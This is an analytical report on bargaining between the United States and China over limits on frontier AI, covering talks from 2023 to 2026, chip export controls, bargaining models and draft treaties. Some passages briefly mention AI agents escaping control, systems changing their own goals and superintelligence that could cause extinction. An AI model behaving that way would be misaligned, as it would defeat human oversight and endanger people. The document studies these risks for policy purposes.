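# Bargaining in international negotiations over limits on frontier AI

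## The talks so far and the basic terms of bargaining

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Officials of the United States and China, whose companies lead that work, have met several times since November 2023 to discuss its dangers. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and had made statements about keeping AI under human control. None of these steps limits AI development, and no other government had accepted such a limit by then.

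### What a limit would restrict, and who could grant it

A government could limit frontier AI at several points. It could restrict training runs, the computations, often months long, that produce a model. Such proposals usually set a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A government could also cap how many advanced chips a company may buy or run together. It could restrict deployment by requiring a finished model to pass certain tests before the developer releases it to the public or the armed forces. And it could restrict automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors, for instance by making developers wait some months before using a new model to help build the next one.

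The choice of limit matters because each one leaves some activity unrestricted. A deployment rule still lets companies run their strongest models internally. A compute threshold restricts less each year, as engineers learn to get more from the same number of operations. A cap on chips costs more because it affects every use of them, including ordinary commercial ones. A CNN analysis from September 2026, which Newsbomb published in Greek as *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, compared a serious agreement with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. It named two possible forms for such an agreement, either restrictions on AI development or mutual transparency between the American and Chinese industries.

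Private companies train the frontier models in the United States, so an American negotiator who offers a limit is making a promise that those companies would have to keep. The president can tighten export rules and sign international agreements, but holding domestic developers to a ceiling for years would probably require legislation. So far the White House has preferred voluntary commitments. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls a month later. These promises cover safeguards and do not limit the size of the models the companies can build. China's leadership could impose a limit by order, but it too would have to enforce the order on private firms.

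### The vocabulary of bargaining

In a small example that illustrates the terms, country A is ahead in AI and country B is behind. They are negotiating a single number, *t*, the months that developers in both countries must wait before using a new model to build the next. Any agreement gives A extra safety worth 12 points, but A loses 2 points of its lead for every month of waiting, so it values a deal at 12 − 2*t*. B gains 3 points a month, because waiting lets it catch up and lowers the risk of an accident that would also affect B. But B loses 6 points by letting inspectors into its data centers, so it values a deal at 3*t* − 6.

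The no-deal outcome is what a party expects to get if the talks fail. Here it is continued racing, which both countries score at zero. (Negotiation textbooks use the term BATNA, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", for the best course open to a party without a deal.) A party's reservation point is the worst set of terms it would still prefer to its no-deal outcome. A gains from any wait shorter than six months and B from any wait longer than two, so their reservation points lie just inside those figures. The range of possible agreement lies between these points. For example, a wait of four months would give A 4 points and B 6. If A had valued the extra safety at only 3 points, it would have refused any wait longer than a month and a half, and no range would exist because B needs more than two months. Better diplomacy could not then produce a deal without a change in a party's valuation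 or in the package.

Leverage is the ability to obtain better terms, usually because failure would hurt the other side more. Suppose a serious accident persuades A's government that continued racing is worth −6 to it instead of zero. A now gains from any wait shorter than nine months, so B can hold out for eight, which A would have refused before the accident, even though B is no stronger. A could also gain leverage by cutting off B's supply of chips. If that lowered B's no-deal outcome to −3, B would settle for a wait of little more than one month.

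A take-it-or-leave-it offer is one presented as final. Suppose B proposes five months and A believes that B will walk away if it refuses. A accepts, because five months is worth 2 points to it and no deal is worth zero, although it would have preferred three months. If A doesn't believe that B will walk away, it counters with three months and the talks continue. The force of the offer therefore depends on what the other side believes will happen if it refuses. A take-it-or-leave-it offer with a deadline and a threat is an ultimatum.

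In real negotiations, governments do not publish their reservation points and have reason to misstate them. They bargain over many issues at once, so they can make agreement on one depend on agreement on another, which is called linkage. In negotiations over frontier AI, a government may also badly misjudge its own no-deal outcome, because experts disagree about how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. Much of the diplomacy since 2023 has been about how large that danger is, with relatively little about the terms of a deal.

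### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times described the meeting as the first high-level American-Chinese discussion of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, a "red phone." The two sides agreed to begin government talks in 2024.

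Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the two delegations explained their views of the risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco. The ministry did not mention an emergency line. It said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that its delegates objected to American "restrictions and suppression". Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a less cordial account, in which the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic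 concern and turned to export controls, and neither account includes a new commitment.

Biden and Xi reached an understanding when they met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report written two years later for Volny.centrum.cz, the presidents agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. The second version is narrower, because an army could let software sort early-warning data, which belongs to command and control, and still leave the decision to launch with a president. Either version restricts one use of AI and leaves a country free to train any model it likes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the understanding mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal". He urged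 the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Interest returned in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. In the terms of the example, both sides now had reason to rate their no-deal outcomes lower.

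On 14 May, during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state actors. He said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent described a protocol with a specific purpose, while Guo described a forum, which fits a wider difference in how the two governments presented the visit. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit refers to historic deals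 for workers, farmers and industry, and Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that Washington had advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine of strategic stability.

The dialogue first met in September, during trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York on 20 September to prepare for a state visit by Xi, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. The Chinese state news agency, in a report published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the mechanism for economic and trade consultation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold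 first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already met in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under that mechanism. The officials running these talks are responsible for tariffs, so they could trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another more easily than the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks. However, the published outcomes list both AI and tariffs without making either depend on the other.

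Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House released its list of results late on the last evening. According to the summary in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the governments would create a bilateral channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. The 26 September bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), contains the same two items in nearly the same words, apart from the dialogue's name.

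The two governments differed on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and Trump added that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The difference is minor, but one government had announced an agreement that the other declined to confirm, and the same thing happened two months later over a more important matter.

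They also gave the dialogue different roles in their policies. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China, which had long favored broad multilateral rules, was now adopting the narrower American approach of safety talks and warnings between particular parties. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports Guo's answer that the United Nations should remain the main channel. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, an English report of the same briefing, quotes Guo calling the bilateral talks "an important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone. It also lists subjects that Bessent had raised for later rounds: AI agents that escape control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

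Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need domestic rules obliging its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up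 AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, though it mentioned an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described the new dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest that anything officials have put forward in these talks comes to the development process, but it is an American expectation about sharing methods and would not oblige any developer to run a test or hold back a model that failed one.

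Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two other versions from the same interview: AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the other two cover only major operations and might be satisfied by one officer's approval at the start.

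The Chinese account supports the general idea but none of the details. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Czech report notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no particular restriction on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The evidence for a specific military commitment is thus one American official's description of a private conversation, whereas the Lima understanding at least concerned an identifiable decision.

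Trump described the result more loosely as "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The two countries were still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and Chinese officials had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips. The newspaper also reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, which is weaker than the September announcements.

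### The November round and the Miami summit

The Commerce Ministry confirmed that the next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams were working out the agenda and the list of participants. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the session as due that month and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system.

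It is unclear whether the 27 November session took place. By 5 December, no report had come to light that it had met or that the governments had postponed it. Chinese state media reported September's New York exchange within a day, so a week of silence makes a formal session somewhat doubtful, though officials could still have met quietly.

The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit of large economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Xi's attendance was not quite certain. The State Department announced it on 12 November, but Chinese officials had not confirmed it at the time, La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026) reports. Trump later told Fox News that Xi would come and that the two would meet, in an interview quoted in AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си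 Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, Trump said only that China would be represented in some form, according to MyPortal's *Τραμπ*.

The two presidents would arrive in Miami with mostly trade issues to settle, including reciprocal tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* lists the American priorities for the G20 year as lighter regulation, affordable energy, and technology and innovation. Officials could still use the meeting to settle the rules of the incident channel, but nothing in the announced plans points to a limit on frontier AI.

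### What each government has ruled out

Trump rejected international control of the technology at the APEC summit. According to VOA, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though the technology has "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". Within days he also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. The statements are compatible, since they leave room for safety rules that the two governments work out between themselves and exclude a global regulator or anything very expensive. The remark about trillions doesn't reveal his reservation point, because a president who might eventually accept a costly limit would have good reason to say the same thing beforehand.

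Chinese government advisers have rejected American developers' calls for a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked institute on AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports modeled on those in civil aviation. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, accepted that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but still preferred continuous monitoring of models to a slower pace.

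Advisers do not speak for the leadership, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a foreign ministry statement would be. But their remarks are consistent with the official record, in which Chinese delegates have asked for a United Nations process, human control and an end to chip restrictions, and have never proposed a ceiling on development. The Americans have not proposed one either. Gong's compulsory incident reports, however, are close to what Triolo thought each government would need at home before an incident channel could work.

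## Working out what each side would accept

Governments keep their reservation points secret, but a negotiator can estimate them in four steps: describe what will happen if the talks fail, value that outcome for each side, work out how much better the two sides would do with an agreement, and ask who loses more while the talks go on. Every step involves guesses, and in AI some are very rough, so the exercise is most useful for finding out which guesses matter.

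### Valuing a failure

If there is no deal on frontier AI, the race continues, and one way to estimate what that is worth to each side is to list how the race could end. Suppose either the leader or the follower reaches a decisive level of AI first, or a serious accident harms both. Each side scores finishing first at 6, finishing second at 1 and an accident at −4. If the leader has a 60% chance of finishing first, the follower has a 20% chance, and the chance of an accident is 20%, the race is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3 to the leader and 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 1 to the follower.

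Suppose also that an agreement would be worth 10 in total, which the two sides could divide by setting terms such as the length of a waiting period or the number of chips the leader sells. The leader will refuse anything below 3 and the follower anything below 1. That leaves a joint gain of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 for them to bargain over.

In this example the joint gain depends on the risk of an accident and hardly at all on who is ahead. If both governments estimated that risk at 40%, and the chances of finishing first fell proportionally to 45% for the leader and 15% for the follower, the no-deal outcomes would fall to 1.25 and −0.25 and the joint gain would rise to 9. If the risk instead stayed at 20% but the lead widened, giving the leader a 70% chance of finishing first and the follower 10%, the no-deal outcomes would be 3.5 and 0.5, and the joint gain would still be 6. A wider lead lets the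 leader demand better terms, but it does not increase what the two sides together gain from a deal.

### What each country would fall back on

The American position rests mainly on computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research group expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China has made up part of the difference by smuggling and renting chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, which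 could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but it has sometimes loosened the limits. In late 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a good chip but not the best, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that from 15 January 2026 officials reviewed such sales case by case rather than with a presumption of refusal. In May, guidance from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), confirmed that Chinese-owned companies still needed licenses for advanced chips they obtained abroad. They could, however,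 rent chips owned by others.

The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of combined chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small number for a frontier developer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them out in this way. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

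Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that companies already renting to Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, which takes them to mid-February 2027. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they can tighten or relax the control without rewriting the rule. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. The Treasury was therefore involved in the control while its secretary, Bessent, was leading the AI dialogue with China.

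It is harder to say how far behind Chinese models are. Epoch AI found that they trailed American ones on a broad index of capabilities by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Estimates for hacking skills are somewhat lower. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for V4 Pro and another Chinese model, both of which anyone can download. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months, while an American government institute estimated four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers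 say*.

The trend is just as unclear. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on one benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best American model scored 65 on a different index and the best Chinese model 47, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as chips became harder to rent. A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how many months one side leads by, because strong models can bunch near the top of an easy test. A lag of four to nine months fits most of these figures. All of the figures compare released models, so a government that knows what its own companies are holding back may estimate the gap differently.

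China's strongest leverage comes from outside AI. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and disk drives, and it produces nearly all the gallium that some specialized chips need. It has already restricted such exports in trade disputes with the United States, and replacing them with supplies from new mines and refineries elsewhere would take years. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

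The last of the four steps is to judge how much each side loses by waiting, which depends on which trend one believes. China's position gets worse every month if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia and Chinese companies lose their rented chips, but the American position gets worse if Chinese models are catching up anyway. Politics probably makes the American side more impatient, since Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Xi has no term limit.

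### Three ways to divide the gain

The reservation points show that the leader in the example will get between 3 and 9. To narrow that range, an analyst needs a theory of how the two sides bargain.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) set out four conditions that a reasonable division should meet. The parties should not waste any of the value. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. The division should not depend on the units in which each party measures its benefits, and it should not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Nash proved that the only division meeting all four conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal outcomes. If the leader gets *x* and the follower *y*, with *x* + *y* = 10, the product is (*x* − 3)(*y* − 1). It peaks at 9, when the leader gets 6 and the follower 4, while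 a division of 7 and 3 gives 8. Where the parties can shift value one for one, as here, Nash's solution gives each side its no-deal outcome and splits the joint gain equally.

Nash's approach leaves out who makes offers and when. In the opposite extreme, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If the leader makes the offer and the follower is sure that no other will come, the follower does better by accepting anything above 1. The leader therefore offers barely more than that and keeps about 9. If the follower makes the only offer, it keeps about 7 and the leader gets 3. Each side's share thus changes by about 6 depending on which side can convince the other that its offer is final, which is hard to do between governments that will meet again.

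In Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), one party proposes a division, and the other either accepts or waits a round and makes a counteroffer. A discount factor measures how much value a gain keeps when it is delayed by one round. At 0.9, it is worth 90% as much. Suppose the leader's factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.8, so the follower is less patient, and both keep receiving their no-deal payoffs during the talks. Delay then reduces only the value of the joint gain of 6. Let *x* be the share of the 6 that the leader keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share that the follower keeps when it proposes. The leader offers just enough to stop the follower from waiting, so 6 − *x* = 0.8*y*. By the same reasoning, 6 − *y* = 0.9*x*. The solution is *x* ≈ 4.3 and *y* ≈ 2.1. If the leader proposes first, it ends up with 3 + 4.3 = 7.3 and the follower with 1 + 1.7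 = 2.7.

The leader gets more than it would under the Nash division mostly because it is more patient than the follower. It would still get 6.9 if the follower made the first offer. If both had a discount factor of 0.9 and the leader made the first offer, it would get only 6.2, close to Nash's figure. In Rubinstein's model, the follower accepts the first offer because each side knows exactly how patient the other is and what it expects without a deal. Real negotiators don't know this, so the model is better at showing which way impatience moves the terms than at predicting when the two sides will sign.

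### Threats that lower both sides' no-deal outcomes

Now suppose the leader imposes a control on chips that lowers its own no-deal payoff from 3 to 2.5, because its companies lose sales, and lowers the follower's from 1 to 0. The value of an agreement stays at 10.

| | Before the control (leader, follower) | After the control (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Talks fail | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 0 |
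| Nash division | 6 and 4 | 6.25 and 3.75 |
| Final offer by the leader | about 9 and 1 | about 10 and 0 |
| Alternating offers, leader first | 7.3 and 2.7 | 7.9 and 2.1 |

Under the Nash division, the control leaves the leader 0.25 better off if there is a deal and 0.5 worse off if the talks fail. If the control does not change the chance of a deal, it benefits the leader only if that chance is above two-thirds. Under alternating offers, the leader keeps more of what the follower gives up, so a chance of about 47% is enough. The control might also change the chance of a deal. It increases the joint gain to 7.5, which should make a deal more likely, but it could also persuade the follower that concessions invite more pressure.

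Only the difference between the two no-deal payoffs affects the Nash division, so the other side can cancel the effect of a control. Suppose the follower answers with a ban on mineral exports that lowers the leader's no-deal payoff by 1 and its own by 0.5. The no-deal payoffs are now 1.5 and −0.5, and the Nash division returns to 6 and 4. After two rounds of threats, the parties would get the same deal as before, but both would be much worse off if they failed to agree.

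The figures for the control are based on the assumption that lost sales outweigh any benefit to the leader from a slower rival. That may be wrong for chips. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. In that case, the leader's no-deal payoff might rise, and it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. According to TechRadar, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If so, stopping H200 sales would cost Nvidia little but also put little pressure on China. The remote-access rule probably gives more leverage, because Chinese developers were using the rented chips.

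### Why a deal that both would prefer can fail

In all these models, the parties agree whenever there is a joint gain. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight even though war destroys value they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with a probability of 60%, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The first state expects 50 from war and the second 30, so any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both. Fearon found that rational governments might still miss such a division, mainly because they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent or because they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thought them less important. His argument applies to an AI race only as far as governments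 believe that racing, like war, destroys value.

In the example, the leader's final offer can fail if the follower has private information. Suppose the follower may have made secret progress, which would raise its no-deal payoff from 1 to 4. The follower would accept an offer of slightly more than 4 in either case, leaving the leader with about 6. An offer of slightly more than 1 leaves the leader with about 9 if the follower is weak, but only its no-deal payoff of 3 if the follower is strong and refuses. If the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the follower is weak, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 on average, so the leader makes it. The talks then have a 30% chance of failing, even though a deal with a strong follower would have produced a joint gain of 3.

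The follower can't solve this by saying that it is strong, since a weak follower would say the same. It would have to show its new model or its hidden chips, and the leader could then copy the model or cut off the supply of chips. The room for error may be large, since the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each government believed that it had a 90% chance of finishing first and that an accident could not happen, each would value the race at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, and no division of 10 would satisfy both.

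A commitment problem can block a deal even when both sides have full information. Suppose the payoffs are now yearly and last five years. Under a limit that both keep, the leader gets 6 a year and the follower 4. But the limit allows the follower to catch up after one year, and from then on the follower could break the agreement and take 5 a year, leaving the leader with 1. The leader expects this, so it values the deal at 6 + 4 × 1 = 10, less than the 15 from five years of racing. Both would prefer a lasting limit, which would give them 30 and 20. The follower could promise to keep the limit, but would gain by breaking that promise once it caught up. Negotiators would need terms that slow the shift in strength or reveal a breach in time to respond.

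The American record on chips creates the same difficulty for China. Within about a year, Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 and then closed off much of the rental market. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit in return for chips would have to consider how long the supply would last, because case-by-case licensing lets Washington tighten a control as easily as relax it.

An agreement can also create new dangers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A that recommends how governments should handle powerful AI. It would leave the United States and China each able to destroy the other's AI computing power, but only by losing its own. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government might use this ability for unrelated reasons, for instance because its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did. It also objects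 that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they go that far. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that governments could handle disputes case by case, and that even a loosely structured agreement would improve on the present situation. He may be right that it would be an improvement, but a government would be accepting a definite new vulnerability in return for protection against a danger it is unsure about, so the lack of a procedure could keep it from signing.

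### Does the side that is behind want limits more?

Plan A assumes China will want a deal because it is losing. In the scenario, the United States has a clear lead by 2029 and a larger stock of chips that will extend it, so China would lose its power without an agreement. The essay's author doubts this for three reasons. The present lead of perhaps eight months may shrink. AI may advance too slowly for an eight-month lead to bring general dominance. Even if the lead would bring dominance, Beijing might not foresee it. China has the motive Plan A describes only if all three doubts are wrong. If each independently had a 60% chance of being wrong, the chance that China has this motive would be only about 22%. The author adds that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots, rare earths and much else, and that it would be strange for such a confident power to accept one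 of the most invasive agreements in history because of a few years' developments in one technology.

Kokotajlo conceded that there would be much less reason to expect China to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realize how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. But he argued that the United States would then want a deal more, since the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to want one. The critic accepted this. The reply holds in the three-ending example, where the joint gain is 6 whoever is ahead. But it is not a defense of the original prediction about China, and it assumes that the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If the follower is confident of catching up and the leader is confident of staying ahead, neither has much reason to make concessions.

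The trailing side's aims are also somewhat unclear. A country with a low no-deal payoff will accept worse terms than it otherwise would, but it may still ask for something other than limits. At Geneva in 2024 the Chinese delegates complained about chip controls, and at the Hong Kong forum in December 2026 Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown. So far China has mostly asked for the means to catch up. McGuire attributes this to China's belief that it can close an eight-month gap. McGuire expects Beijing to take limits seriously only if the gap is wide and growing fast and American AI frightens it, and recommends the tightest possible export controls to create those conditions. In the example, a wider lead alone leaves the joint gain unchanged, so such controls would help by correcting the follower's overconfidence.

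The difficulty with this strategy is on the American side. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Each time the lead grows, people seem to find a new reason to worry, such as China's electricity supply or its engineers. Qian argues that many of these worries are misplaced. For example, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and extra electricity is of limited use without advanced chips. A large and secure lead could also remove the need for a deal. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if export controls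 and strong security preserved such a lead, the United States might be able to control frontier development through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while. By the time China wanted limits, the American government might no longer see a reason to accept any itself.

The remote-access rule will partly test McGuire's view. If that view is right, Chinese officials should show more interest in limits as their companies run short of chips. The advisers in Hong Kong showed none about two weeks after the rule took effect, but that was very early, and the companies that rent chips to Chinese customers have until February to obtain licenses.

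## Choosing the parties and the order of issues

A negotiator who knows roughly what the other side would accept must still decide who else should take part and which issues to raise first. In the waiting-period example, countries A and B could agree on anything between two and six months. Suppose a third country, C, could catch up with both of them while they wait. If C stays outside the deal, A expects less safety from it, say 7 points instead of 12, and so gains only if the wait is shorter than three and a half months. If C joins with a veto and refuses to wait more than three months, the range is even narrower, but the safety benefit returns to 12 points. With a wait of two and a half months, A's net gain is 7 points if C is inside and 2 if C is outside. A could therefore offer C concessions worth almost 5 points for joining and still be better off than with C outside.

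Real negotiators face the same trade-off. Adding parties leaves fewer outsiders who can undermine a deal but more members who can block it.

### Starting with the two leading powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a full draft treaty that starts with the United States and China. The treaty would ban large training runs and much AI research, possibly for decades. MIRI, an American non-profit, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

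An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the two countries as its only initial members. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits alone, but only for thirty days. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A country that joined later would therefore have to accept rules it could not change, unless the council admitted it as a member.

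Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Much of the draft therefore deals with non-members. Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and members would stop exporting such chips and the machines that make them to non-members.

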